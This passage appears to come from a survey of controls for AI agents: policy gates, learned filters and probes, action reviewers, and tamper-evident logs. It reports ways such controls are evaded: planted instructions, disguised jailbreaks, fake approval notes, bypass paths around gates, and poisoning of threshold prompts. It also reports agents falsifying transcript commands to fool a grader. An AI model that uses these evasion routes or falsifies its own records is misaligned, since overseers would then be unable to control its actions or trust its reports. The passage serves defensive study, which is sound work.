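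Even an exact rule can be hard to check for mistakes. An operator might want to know whether a new rule can ever block anything, since a rule that can't is probably an error. Ray shows that no program can always answer this if the policy language has two counters that can go up, go down and be tested for zero. Two such counters can simulate any computer program, so the question becomes as hard as predicting whether an arbitrary program will ever stop, which Alan Turing proved impossible in general. Spending caps avoid the problem because their totals only go up. Once a total has passed the cap, its exact size no longer matters, leaving a finite number of cases to check. A less expressive policy language can therefore be safer to use.

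### Violations and completed tasks

Reddy and colleagues found a case where gates both reduced violations and increased the number of tasks an agent completed. They used the airline part of τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks in which an agent must follow a written policy. The benchmark's tools accept any well-formed request. The cancellation tool, for example, checks that a booking exists but not whether the fare allows cancellation. In 78% of the failures they observed, the final database was wrong and no tool had reported an error.

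The success rate of GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, rose from 29.6% to 42.0% over 250 runs when four added short programs compared each proposed change with the policy and the current database. A repeat with 750 new runs gave almost the same gain. The share of tasks that the model completed in all five attempts rose from 8% to 26%.

Success rose because a forbidden change would have left the database in the wrong state, and refusing it with a reason gave the agent a chance to find a permitted solution. In one task, the customer gives false information to obtain a cancellation. Agents with the gate handled this correctly in all 16 runs, compared with at most one in 16 without it, because the gate checks the booking record rather than what the customer says. But a refusal doesn't always lead to recovery. In another task, the gate repeatedly blocked the agent, which failed all five times.

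Most of the benefit came from one gate. All 161 of the cancellation gate's checked refusals were correct, compared with only two of 42 for the gate on baggage changes. A deterministic program gives the same answer every time, even if that answer is wrong. Reddy and colleagues used the same tasks to write and test the gates, so the gain might be smaller on new tasks.

Gates help less when the tools already enforce the policy. In the retail part of the benchmark, where many tools do, the success rate fell from 62.5% to 57.8% with a set of gates, though the difference could be due to chance. One gate mistakenly blocked corrected retries, which explains much of the drop.

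Stronger models seem to benefit too, but less consistently. With GPT-5.2, Reddy and colleagues measured an increase from 61.2% to 71.6%, though they did not repeat the test. Palumbo and colleagues ran FORGE with GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Average success rose from 74.7% to 81.5% on airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on retail tasks. GPT-5.2 accounted for most of the airline gain, and Gemini did slightly worse with the gate than without it. Developers have since released considerably stronger models, which may break the policy less often and so benefit less from the gate.

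Yu and colleagues measured violations directly, using an open-weight model with 26 billion parameters. The share of database changes that broke the policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6% in the airline tasks and from 30.8% to 6.9% in retail. The airline agent also made 116 changes instead of 353, and its task success did not fall, so many of the changes it no longer made were probably unnecessary. The 66.3% figure depends on a strict reading of the policy's requirement for customer confirmation, and a looser reading lowers it to 36.8%.

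### The cost of stopping planted instructions

Gates reduce useful work more when they have to stop planted instructions. AgentDojo, a benchmark of banking, travel and office tasks, hides an attacker's commands in the content an agent reads. Palumbo and colleagues tested GPT-4o on it, repeating the user's request after each tool result as a basic defence. Adding FORGE cut the attackers' success rate from 14.1% to 0.9%. In runs with no attack, it also cut the share of tasks completed from 83.7% to 62.5%.

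A stricter policy refused any consequential action once untrusted content had entered the agent's context. It reduced attacks slightly further, to 0.6%, but the agent completed only 33.2% of ordinary tasks. FORGE's policy checks where each argument came from, so an agent that has read an untrusted web page can still pay an account that the user named. Most of the difference in completed tasks comes from how precisely each policy defines the danger. Yu and colleagues cite figures showing that CaMeL also lowered task completion, by 3 to 32 percentage points depending on the model.

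The source of a gate's rules can affect how well it blocks attacks. Yu and colleagues tested their own gate and Progent on AgentDojo's banking tasks with the same model. Attacks succeeded 46.5% of the time with no defence, 5.6% with Progent and never with their gate. Most of Progent's failures came from two requests, one of which was to pay a bill "like last month". Progent wrote its rules from the user's request, which in this case did not name an account, so the rules could allow a payment to the attacker's account. Yu and colleagues' gate used a standing rule from the bank's policy that allowed payments only to people the user had named or paid before.

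That standing rule also blocked legitimate work. In the second of those tasks, the user asked the assistant to pay a bill stored in a file. The correct account number appeared only in the file, so the gate refused the legitimate payment along with the attacker's. The share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 79.2% to 70.8% with the gate and to 62.5% with Progent, but with only 16 tasks, the difference between the gate and Progent could be chance. The comparison also comes from the developers of one of the systems and covers only the version of Progent that writes its own rules. Progent's developers report no successful attacks with hand-written rules.

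Sistla and colleagues replayed recordings of command-line agents' work through Tether. It blocked all 344 attacks within its scope and wrongly blocked 74 of 1,590 harmless recordings, or 4.7%. In 50 of those 74, the agent had edited a protected file that its task did not mention, which some operators would want to stop anyway. In another 17, the agent had run a broad search that opened secret files along with everything else.

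The perfect score comes from a test that left out recordings with background processes and database operations, which Tether can block but not yet follow in detail. The test also left out attacks that can only be detected by judging content, such as malicious code written into a file that the agent was supposed to edit. Between 22% and 28% of the recordings, depending on the benchmark, needed such judgement. The researchers had also refined their policy using recordings from the benchmarks, so it would probably produce more false blocks at first in a new workplace.

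The delay from checking is small by comparison. The NOMOS gate decides in microseconds, and FORGE's median decision took less than a millisecond on τ²-bench. Uchibeke measured a median of 53 milliseconds for a system that also checks and signs credentials. The agent's response to a refusal takes longer. In a test of FORGE, a group of agents researching drug safety had to get approval before reading certain records. Without the gate they made 40 unauthorised requests over 15 runs, and with it none got through. The gate raised average running time from 59 to 67 seconds, mainly because agents that were refused then asked for approval and tried again. Their answers were correct in all 15 runs both with and without the gate.

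### Paths around the gate

Even a perfect rule has no effect on actions that bypass the check enforcing it. Suppose an assistant's transfer tool has a spending cap, but the assistant can also write and run programs. It could write a program that uses a stored credential to contact the bank's service directly, and the cap would not apply.

Toyoda and colleagues listed 15 paths by which an agent's decision can take effect, including a call to a remote tool server, a direct network connection, a program left running in the background and a job handed to the computer's scheduler. They then worked out which paths a control can check from each of the positions that operators use. The table shows four of these positions to illustrate the range. The *kernel* in the last row is the core of the operating system, which handles every program's requests to open files or use the network.

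| Position of the control | Paths it always checks, out of 15 | What it can inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway in front of remote tool servers | 1 | Full content of each tool request |
| Gateway that also carries local tool traffic | 3 | Full content of each tool request |
| Permission checks inside the harness | 5 | Tool name, arguments and session |
| Operating-system kernel | 13 | Files and network addresses, but not which tool or session was involved |

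The positions that reveal most about an action's purpose cover the fewest paths. A kernel control can detect a connection to the bank but usually can't tell whether the payment is for $50 or $50,000. Combining a gateway with checks in the harness still leaves gaps, because five of the 15 paths, including background programs and scheduled jobs, bypass every position outside the kernel. A firewall can close some of these gaps by blocking all direct network connections, which is often easier than inspecting them.

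These figures count kinds of path, so they don't show what share of an agent's actions is checked. An agent might send nearly all its actions through a gateway that checks only one of the 15 kinds of path. The counts also don't measure whether a control makes the right decision about an action it checks.

To test the analysis, Toyoda and colleagues ran 15 scripted actions under each arrangement and compared every control's records with an independent record from the kernel. With both a gateway and harness checks in place, all seven tool calls went through a check. The other eight actions, which included writing files, starting programs and reading credentials, took effect without being checked.

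The kernel control they tested covered much less than it could in theory. It checked seven of the 15 actions and missed all the tool calls, because it monitored only some of the operations that pass through the kernel. The scripted actions used only four of the 15 paths, so the results for the other 11 come from analysis of the designs. But the measured gap is a good reason to test a product's coverage before relying on it.

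### Old rules, new paths and untested boundaries

Fixed limits handle unfamiliar inputs better than trained refusals do, because a rule about sums or recipients doesn't depend on a request's wording. Yu and colleagues found that three rules covered nine kinds of attack on the banking tasks, because most of the attacks tried to send money or data to a destination the user had not named. The rules also stopped every attack when the agent switched to an unrelated model, Llama 3.3 70B.

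Fixed limits can block legitimate work that is unfamiliar. For example, a rule that allows payments only to known recipients will refuse the first payment to a new landlord. Changing the model can also expose faults in a gate. When Reddy and colleagues moved their gates from the small model to GPT-5.2, results on three tasks got worse, which they attribute to the gates.

A fixed limit can also go out of date, like the approved list after a supplier is sold. FORGE's policy is fixed before the agent starts, and its guarantee covers only what the policy states. Progent's task-by-task rules can adapt to new circumstances, but then a language model sets the limit and can leave a gap, as with last month's bill.

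Language models can also help people keep standing rules up to date by translating a revised policy document into code, but their drafts need checking. In NOMOS, a model turned "authenticate the user before any action" into a rule that blocked every tool until the user had been authenticated, including the two tools that perform authentication, so no conversation could get past it. Automatic checks repaired or rejected 37% of the draft rules for airline tasks and 13% of those for retail because of structural faults like this one. Another rule, from an earlier stage of development, was well formed but refused 96% of the relevant calls in runs that had completed their tasks properly. The researchers caught it by replaying old transcripts through the gate, which any operator with good records could do before switching on a new rule.

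An adversary who adapts will look for harmful actions that the rule permits. In eight of 288 attacks on the NOMOS gate, the agent sent the money to someone the user had paid before, which the policy allowed, instead of to the attacker. This is harmless to most users unless the attacker is one of those earlier recipients. An adversary can also look for a path that the gate doesn't cover. When Sistla and colleagues set an AI agent to attack an early version of Tether, the agent succeeded in 40% of attempts, partly because Tether did not track *hard links*, which give one file a second name. After two rounds of repairs, the rate fell to zero. Such repairs stop the same trick from working again, but they don't protect against a path that nobody has found yet.

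A limit can also fail because the boundary it depends on is missing. In the test incidents of 2026, developers relied on a network restriction that a misconfiguration had removed. Toyoda and colleagues guard against this in their experiments by first attempting an action that the policy must deny. The run starts only after the control has blocked the action and recorded the refusal. A similar check, such as trying to reach an outside website from inside the sandbox, would probably have revealed the open connections in Irregular's tests.

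Testing that a boundary refuses a forbidden action would not have been enough in the Hugging Face case, where OpenAI had tested its sandbox and the agents found a way around it. A refusal shows that the boundary is switched on and stops that one action, but an agent can go on to try others.

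## Learned filters that block outputs and actions as they happen

The email assistant needs a learned filter for the rule on personal data. Such a filter reads an email, or a command an agent is about to run, and scores how likely it is to break the rule. The gate blocks anything that scores at or above a *threshold* the operator sets in advance.

Some filters are separate language models trained as classifiers. Others are general-purpose models that receive a written policy and return a verdict. A third kind, the *probe*, is a small classifier that reads the guarded model's *activations*, the numbers that model computes internally while processing text. Probes add the least computation of the three, and very little overall, because the guarded model has to compute its activations anyway.

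### Setting the threshold

In this hypothetical example, the assistant drafts 10,000 emails a month, 20 of which would leak personal data, and its filter sorts them into four bands of risk. For each band, the last two columns give the error rates if the gate blocks that band and every band above it.

| Score | Leaks | Harmless emails | Miss rate | False-block rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | 10 | 10 | 50% | 0.1% |
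| High | 6 | 90 | 20% | 1% |
| Medium | 3 | 900 | 5% | 10% |
| Low | 1 | 8,980 | 0% | 100% |

Lowering the threshold from "high" to "medium" stops three more leaks but also blocks 900 more harmless emails. A hospital might accept that, but a marketing firm probably wouldn't.

No other rule based on the same scores can improve on this trade-off. Suppose the operator will tolerate 100 false blocks. Blocking the top two bands reaches that limit and catches 16 leaks. Any other rule would have to let some of those emails through to block emails from a lower band. Letting the whole "high" band through would avoid 90 false blocks but miss six leaks. Blocking a tenth of the "medium" band instead would bring back the 90 false blocks and catch only 0.3 of a leak on average. Any such swap catches fewer leaks because the lower bands contain fewer leaks per harmless email.

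Statisticians know this result as the Neyman–Pearson lemma. It gives the lowest possible false-block rate for each miss rate, and Ray uses it to show that no rule or combination of filters can do better with the same information. A better model might extract a more useful score from the same email, but only up to the limit of what the text reveals. To improve further, the filter needs other evidence, such as whether the recipient already has the file.

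A filter set to guarantee a low miss rate can block many harmless instructions. Ray had 23 models judge 132 short instructions and set each model's threshold to keep the miss rate below a chosen target. With a target of 5%, every model's threshold blocked every instruction. With a target of 10%, Google's Gemma 2 9B missed 1% of violations but blocked 78% of the harmless instructions. The small sample explains much of this, because half of 35 violations is too few to establish a miss rate as low as 5%.

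### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic built its Constitutional Classifiers to stop people from extracting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Language models generate the classifiers' training examples from a "constitution", a written description of what is and isn't allowed. In the 2025 version, one classifier checked the user's prompt and another checked the answer as the model wrote it.

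Blockchain.News' *Anthropic Reports Classifiers Cut Claude Jailbreak Rate from 86% to 4.4%* (2026) gives the company's main result, a drop in the share of jailbreak attempts that succeeded. According to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the classifiers increased computing by 23.7% and raised the refusal rate on 5,000 ordinary conversations by 0.38 percentage points. Anthropic also invited the public to break the system, and participants found one *universal jailbreak*, a method that works across many forbidden questions.

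Each classifier processed only part of the conversation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) found that attackers could scatter a harmful request through harmless-looking text, or get an answer that made sense only alongside the question. The team switched to an *exchange classifier*, which evaluates the answer together with the prompt. With this extra information, the system refused fewer ordinary requests and resisted attacks better.

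The exchange classifier needed 50% more compute, so the team put a classifier that used less compute in front of it to pick out suspicious exchanges. In the final version, a probe does this screening and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier. The system then uses a weighted average of the probe's and classifier's scores to decide whether to block the exchange.

| Version | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) | Serious jailbreaks found per million attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
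|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe first | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The new design's clearest gain is that it uses less computing. Cunningham and colleagues also compare its final refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, but when they rebuilt the older design, its refusal rate was only 0.073%. Most of the apparent improvement must therefore come from something other than the new design, such as how they set the thresholds.

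The jailbreak figures count attacks that got detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions, and are not miss rates. They are based on 13, two, five and one such attacks, so the differences between the later versions could easily be chance. The team also tested a probe alone on about 7,000 recorded exchanges from earlier attacks, which gives a figure closer to a miss rate. About 1.4% of attacks succeeded at a threshold that refused 0.1% of ordinary chats.

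Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final version in about 1,700 hours of paid attempts. Experts outside that programme found some for the two-stage version, with considerable effort and automated tools.

Anthropic later chose a much more cautious threshold for its model Claude Fable 5. The classifiers also block requests that are probably harmless, which Anthropic describes as a deliberate "safety margin", and this margin is much larger than in any earlier launch. The company told Fortune (2026) that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. When the biology safeguards block a request, Anthropic sends it to Claude Opus 5, which is less capable in biology. A user whose harmless request is blocked then gets a weaker answer instead of none, which makes a cautious threshold more tolerable.

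### Probes for Gemini

Google DeepMind developed probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and its findings informed the probes it now uses in Gemini. Malicious requests are hard to filter because they look much like ordinary security work. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) set their thresholds by counting a false block of ordinary traffic as ten times worse than a missed attack. They reasoned that attacks are very rare, so even a low false-block rate would affect many more people.

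The main probe blocked 0.7% of ordinary coding prompts and missed 8.6% of short attacks. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model prompted to act as a judge, missed the same share of attacks and blocked 0.3% of ordinary prompts. The probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. It blocked 6.7% of legitimate security questions that resembled attacks, compared with 14.1% for Flash.

The researchers also tried relying on the probe when its score was very high or very low and using Flash for the rest. Sending about 8% of prompts to Flash gave a lower overall error than using either alone, although the margins of error were wide.

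### Reviewers of agent actions

Coding agents have traditionally asked users for permission before running a risky command, but many users stop reading these requests. Anthropic tested 1,053 paid participants by replacing one permission request with a clearly dangerous command (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). Participants stopped the command 13.6% of the time, and the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automated reviewer, called auto mode, blocked 89% of the same commands. People might take more care with their own files than in a paid study, but even a mediocre filter can catch more dangerous commands than a tired user.

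Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the original design, in which read-only actions and edits inside the project folder go ahead without review. A language model checks most other actions in two stages. It first makes a quick yes-or-no judgement that leans towards blocking. If that judgement is to block, the model reasons about the action before making a final decision.

The quick stage alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of actions in a sample of 10,000 from Anthropic's staff, and missed 6.6% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. Adding the second stage cut the false-block rate to 0.4% but raised the miss rate to 17%, a rough estimate because there were so few cases. In these misses, the reviewer had usually detected the danger but wrongly counted the user as having consented, for example by treating a request to tidy up a code change as permission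 to overwrite the project's history. On synthetic attempts to send data out, the full system missed 5.7%.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes the equivalent for OpenAI's Codex. The agent works freely inside a sandbox, and a second agent reviews its requests to act outside it. In an illustrative set of 10,000 actions at OpenAI, 720 needed review and the reviewer denied seven. The working agent found a safer alternative for four of the denied actions and asked the user about the other three.

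The Codex reviewer approved 99.1% of requests that users had approved, which implies a false-block rate of about 0.9% if the users were right. Some of those blocks may have been correct, since people readily approve such requests. In synthetic tests, the reviewer missed 9.7% of actions that overstepped the user's wishes and 0.7% of planted-instruction attacks of the main kinds. It runs on a reasoning model, GPT-5.4, so each check takes far more compute than a probe's, but only about 7% of actions need one. Claude Code's reviewer uses a small number of extra tokens for each tool call, and Anthropic no longer charges most subscribers for them.

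The two companies disagree about what a reviewer should see. OpenAI includes the agent's visible messages and the results of its tool calls, but not its hidden reasoning. Anthropic's reviewer sees only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, because an agent's explanation or a planted instruction might lead it to approve something dangerous. When Anthropic included the material it normally leaves out, the reviewer did worse on cases of overstepping.

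Leaving out persuasive text can help because a language model can't reliably ignore it. In theory, the best possible rule could ignore any extra information, so having more wouldn't make it worse. But leaving text out can also hide where a detail came from. If an agent proposes cancelling a job that the user never named, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent found the job number in a search or made it up.

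Performance can be much worse on unclear requests. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 tasks where the user's goal was clear but the risks or the limits on what the agent could touch were not. Of the actions that should have been blocked, 81.0% went ahead. More than a third of the changes the agents made were edits inside the project folder, which the reviewer did not check. Among the 160 actions it did check, it missed 70.3% of violations and wrongly blocked 31.9% of permitted actions. A change of threshold would not explain a rise in both rates, but the cases were also harder to tell apart. Ji and colleagues chose them for that reason, so the figures don't predict everyday performance.

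### After a block

An agent that has an action blocked will usually try something else. Error rates from past traffic don't show what it will try, because the agent produced that traffic without a filter. Ray imagines two agents that behave identically until a filter blocks them, after which one stops and the other proposes a new violation. The old logs can't distinguish them, so the operator has to run the agent with the filter on.

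Ray did this with a small model on tasks that contained planted instructions. A strict filter blocked 78% of the agent's calls and cut successful attacks from 4.7% to 0.4% of runs, but task completion fell from 25.4% to 18.0%. A looser filter blocked 12% of calls and had no clear effect. In a matched comparison of 389 tasks, 29 attacks succeeded only without the looser filter and 22 succeeded only with it. Some of those 22 may be due to ordinary variation between runs, but Ray takes them as evidence that blocking one action can lead the agent into a different attack.

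When auto mode blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction not to look for a way around the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user has to take over. Without this limit, the agent, like an outside attacker, would have more chances to get past the filter with repeated attempts, and it can use the reason for one block to make its next attempt more acceptable.

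Training can make this worse if it rewards a model for getting past a filter. After the 2026 test incidents, Anthropic deployed a classifier that detects attempts to escape a test environment, blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. The company modified the version it uses in training to avoid giving the model an incentive to evade it.

### Long inputs and updated models

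Kramár and colleagues found that probes failed severely when moved from short prompts to very long ones, many of them close to a million *tokens* (the words and word fragments a model processes). The long attacks hid a harmful request among large amounts of ordinary code.

| How the probe combines its readings | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless inputs blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
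| Plain average over the input | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Weighted average | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Weighted average, with training on long inputs | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Highest readings anywhere | 8.4% | 0.0% | 44.0% |
| Highest average over any ten tokens | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |

If a filter averages its readings across all tokens, one malicious sentence among a million harmless tokens hardly affects the score. Taking the highest readings avoids that problem, but a very long input offers many chances for a stray high reading. Averaging over ten tokens at a time smooths out stray readings while keeping the malicious sentence detectable. Training on long inputs worked about as well but made training 22 times as expensive.

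A probe can also fail when the model it monitors changes, even if the inputs stay the same. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on two open-weight models, updated the models and tested the unchanged probes again. Quantization, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save memory, caused a large drop in performance in only 1% to 3% of cases, while further training caused a large drop in 43% to 54%. Probes for personal data were the most fragile. Duan repaired the affected probes with few resources by adjusting the new activations to match the old ones.

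Duan measured how well a probe *ranks* prompts, meaning how often a violation scores higher than a harmless prompt. This measure doesn't detect a uniform rise in scores, which can be a serious problem. If an update raises every score in the email example by one band, the ranking stays the same, but a gate that blocks from "high" upwards stops about 1,000 harmless emails instead of 100.

Real updates can have a similar effect. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) set thresholds to block 1% of harmless prompts and then updated the models. The false-block rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 comparisons and fell by at least half in one. The largest rise was from 1.01% to 15.12%, yet the ranking measure never moved by more than 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. An operator can avoid this by resetting the threshold after each update, using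 a saved set of harmless prompts. This brought the false-block rate back to its target in all of the first nine comparisons.

### The same command in a different situation

A filter can't determine from a command alone whether anyone authorised it. Ray tested this with 123 pairs of identical commands, one prompted by the user and the other by a tool's output. Without that context, a filter can do no better than chance. With it, a judge with 7 billion parameters gave the unauthorised command the higher score 96.7% of the time, but a 3-billion-parameter judge did so only 56.1% of the time, so smaller models may fail to use the context even when they have it.

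Anthropic gave auto mode more of this context after outside testing by Apollo Research, an AI safety company. For example, the reviewer now checks whether a code repository is public or private, because an upload that is routine in a private repository can be a leak in a public one. The miss rate on Apollo's synthetic attacks fell from 12% to 7%. On a set of attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught.

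Claude Code and Codex also let operators adapt these reviewers when a rule changes by editing the written policy. To adapt a probe, its developer would need new training examples, because a probe has no written policy.

### Circumvention

Attackers can lower a filter's score without changing the harmful act. When Ray inserted a short note claiming prior approval into the text that judges read, eight of the 11 judges missed violations more often, by 20 to 60 percentage points. When Kramár and colleagues had another model disguise the attacks, their main probe's miss rate rose from 8.6% to 42.5%, and Flash's from 8.6% to 20.7%. They conclude that their methods do little to stop an attacker who adapts.

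Even a filter that fails to block an attack can make it less useful. Cunningham and colleagues tested two methods that attackers had used to hide requests and answers from the classifiers. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 49% with one method and to 32.3% with the other. The difference between the two suggests that attackers may find other methods that reduce accuracy less.

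The prompts an operator keeps for resetting the threshold also need protection. A threshold with a 1% false-block rate sits just below the top 1% of scores on those prompts. If someone replaces 1% of the prompts with high-scoring harmful ones, the threshold rises to the harmful prompts' scores. In Shire and Kim's tests, the filter caught at most 1.7% of harmful prompts after such a replacement.

### Known dangers and scattered harm

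Filters work best against misuse that a developer can describe in advance and illustrate with many examples, such as requests for help with weapons. They can also work well against planted instructions. Trajectory Labs, a testing company that Anthropic commissioned, tried 72 such attacks ten times each against three Claude models. Only 0.09% succeeded with no reviewer and none succeeded with auto mode on, so the models' own training accounts for nearly all of their resistance. The reviewer made a larger difference for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, where attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with Codex's reviewer, which OpenAI has since updated.

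Honest errors and forbidden shortcuts are harder to catch because the action often looks like a reasonable step towards the user's goal. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent cancels the wrong one, the request looks like an ordinary cancellation. Anthropic's reviewer blocks guesses about targets the user hasn't named, which prevents some errors but also interrupts agents that have guessed correctly. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model hiding its intentions could write requests that look harmless, or do the damage inside the sandbox, which the reviewer doesn't check.

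Harm spread over many steps is harder still to catch. Kramár and colleagues' main probe missed 26.3% of attacks that built up gradually over a conversation, about three times its rate for short attacks. A filter can at least read the whole conversation in such a case. It can't do the same for a propaganda campaign spread over hundreds of separate chats, or for all the chats in which the shop assistant delays refunds for customers who write clumsy English. For large-scale misuse, Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes a system that summarises individual interactions and then examines the summaries for patterns across an account.

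## Logs and review after the fact

Review after the fact can find the scattered harm that filters miss, because a reviewer can compare thousands of actions at once. But reviewers depend on what somebody recorded at the time.

### What a useful log holds

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) explains that investigators need the model's complete inputs as well as the user's request. For the email assistant, these include the operator's instructions and every document that the harness gave the model. Investigators also need records from the software around the model. If the model wrote the correct address and a faulty program cut off the end, the model's transcript alone would not reveal the cause.

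| Part of the record | Example for one email | What a reviewer can't establish without it |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The customer's message and an attached file | Whether a planted instruction prompted the email |
| Reasoning text | A note that the recipient seems to be the customer's adviser | What grounds the model gave |
| Tool calls and results | Recipient, text, attachment and the mail server's reply | What left the company, and whether it arrived |
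| Permissions | The approved list and the policy version in force | Whether the email broke a rule at the time |
| Human approvals | Who approved which recipient and file, and when | Whether anyone authorised this email |
| Identity | Which agent acted, and for whom | Who has to answer for it |

Reasoning text needs the most caution, as Anthropic found when it had to correct its first account of the 2026 incidents.

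A list of completed actions can also mislead. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that tries to send an email, triggers a policy check, changes the content and gets a person's approval on the second attempt. If the log contains only the email that went out, an auditor can't tell whether the agent sent it properly the first time or got around the check.

A single missing field can make a rule impossible to check, however many events the log contains. If the log doesn't record approvals, for instance, nobody can tell from it whether the assistant obtained approval before sending attachments. In experiments, Nian and colleagues recovered some, but not all, of the information about who was responsible without conventional logs.

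Some evidence disappears when the agent stops. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) notes that manipulated text may be in an agent's context only briefly, and that an agent's stored memory changes over time. The harness therefore has to copy both while the agent is running. An attacker may remove a hidden command from a web page before an investigator visits it the next day.

### Three records of one email

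*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through an invented case in which a firm claims that a person approves every external email its agent sends. The firm's policy requires a signed-in person to approve the recipient and the file before the agent sends an email with an attachment. The agent logs its own actions, an authorisation server logs approvals, and a mail gateway logs deliveries.

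The three logs are consistent for an email sent on 4 March. The server recorded a person's approval at 10:02:11, and the gateway delivered the approved file to the approved recipient four seconds later. On 6 March, the agent emailed a press address after someone clicked a confirmation in its chat window, but the server recorded no matching approval. If the server's log is complete for that period, this one email disproves the claim.

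The auditor has no way to find out whether another email was proper. The agent's entry for it lacks the identifier that would link it to an approval, and the firm lost the server's log for that hour when it moved its storage.

Confirming the firm's claim takes much more evidence than disproving it. The auditor needs a matching approval for every email the gateway delivered, and some reason to believe that no mail bypassed the gateway. Even then, the auditor can't tell from the records what the approver understood. That is a serious gap, given how many participants in Anthropic's permission experiment let a dangerous command through.

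### Detecting changes to the record

Operators can make a log *tamper-evident*, so that later changes leave a trace. The usual method relies on a *hash*, a short fingerprint computed from a piece of data. Changing one character produces a different hash, and nobody has a practical way to find other data that produces the same one.

In a *hash chain*, each entry contains the hash of the entry before it. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a log of agents' permissions in which every entry has a sequence number, the previous entry's hash, and its own hash, computed from the sequence number, the previous hash and the entry's content. If someone edits entry 500 to hide a file leak, the entry no longer matches its own hash. If they recompute that hash, entry 501 still contains the old one, so they have to change entry 501 and every entry after it. Deleting entry 500 leaves a gap in the sequence numbers.

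Someone with full control of the database could still rewrite everything from entry 500 onwards. To make this detectable, the operator can regularly deposit the latest hash with an outside party, since a rewritten chain would not reproduce it. Entries made after the latest deposit remain unprotected, so an operator who deposits once a day has up to a day to rewrite them. Without any deposits, outsiders still have to trust the operator. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) makes this point about logs that an organisation keeps within its own systems.

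None of this technology is new. *NovaFabric* (2026) traces linked hashes back to Haber and Stornetta's work on time-stamping. Certificate Transparency, a public log of the certificates that websites use to prove their identity, arranges hashes in a tree so that an auditor can check one entry without reading the rest. The proofs stay small because doubling the number of entries adds only one level to the tree. *Right to History* (2026) cites a design that needs 3 kilobytes of proof for a log of 80 million events. The delay can also be small, and Nian and colleagues measured a median of 8.3 milliseconds for a system that checks each action before it runs and writes a tamper-evident record.

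A tamper-evident log can also allow for privacy. In the aiAuthZ design, the operator can erase an old entry's sensitive contents but keep its hash, so the hash chain still passes verification. An investigator can later confirm what the system decided but can't recover the erased material.

Hash chains protect an entry only after the system has written it. They don't show that the entry is true or that every event was logged. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) describes a tamper-evident recorder for agents and explicitly excludes completeness from its guarantees. To find missing entries, Zhao and colleagues compare the agent's log with a record that the agent doesn't write, such as the mail gateway's list of deliveries.

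Agents also falsified records in a real incident at Hugging Face, which the evaluation organisation METR investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that agents successfully falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, all on a small scale. They made a different command appear in place of the one they had run, to fool an automated grader that they believed would read the transcripts.

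OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately receive. The two statements are hard to reconcile without knowing which copies of the records each refers to. A hash chain would preserve a false command that was in the log from the start. A separate record from the operating system, which the agent can't write to, would be more likely to expose it.

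### What an injured outsider needs

An engineer with a full transcript can trace a leak to one bad instruction. But the customer whose bank details were emailed to a stranger first needs to be told about it, and also needs a reference for the email, the name of the organisation responsible and a way to get the mistake corrected.

In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) reviewed 63 public sources on agents, mostly research papers. They found clear descriptions of monitoring traces in 37, of recovery from a wrong action in two, and of a way to challenge an action in only one. They chose sources rich in technical detail and could assess only what was public, so companies may offer more remedies than these sources describe. But a complaints channel is not much use to an outsider harmed by an agent if the public can't find it.

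Giving the customer the whole transcript might expose other people's data, but a short summary might leave out the evidence the customer needs. Shi and DiFranzo recommend separate views for developers, auditors and affected people, all linked to the same action and source record.

To bring a legal claim, the customer also needs a defendant. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) argues that identifying one takes two links, one from the action to the agent and another from the agent to a specific person or organisation. Without the second link, investigators could see everything an agent did and still not know whom the customer could sue.

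He and colleagues describe a national identity system in China that provides both links while hiding an agent's owner from the businesses it deals with. One government agency knows the owner's identity and another knows which agent belongs to which pseudonym, so an authority has to compel both to trace the owner. Privacy therefore depends on how these institutions are run, and a state that can compel both agencies can identify any registered owner. That owner may also be a front for the party responsible. He and colleagues published their account before the system's planned launch and report no results from its use.

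Privacy can also limit the records available to investigators. Some customers use AI services under *zero data retention*, where the provider doesn't store their inputs and outputs. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* suggests restricting who can use this arrangement, and keeping logs for longer where incidents are more likely or could be more severe. Legal duties to keep logs and report incidents also affect what information outsiders can obtain.

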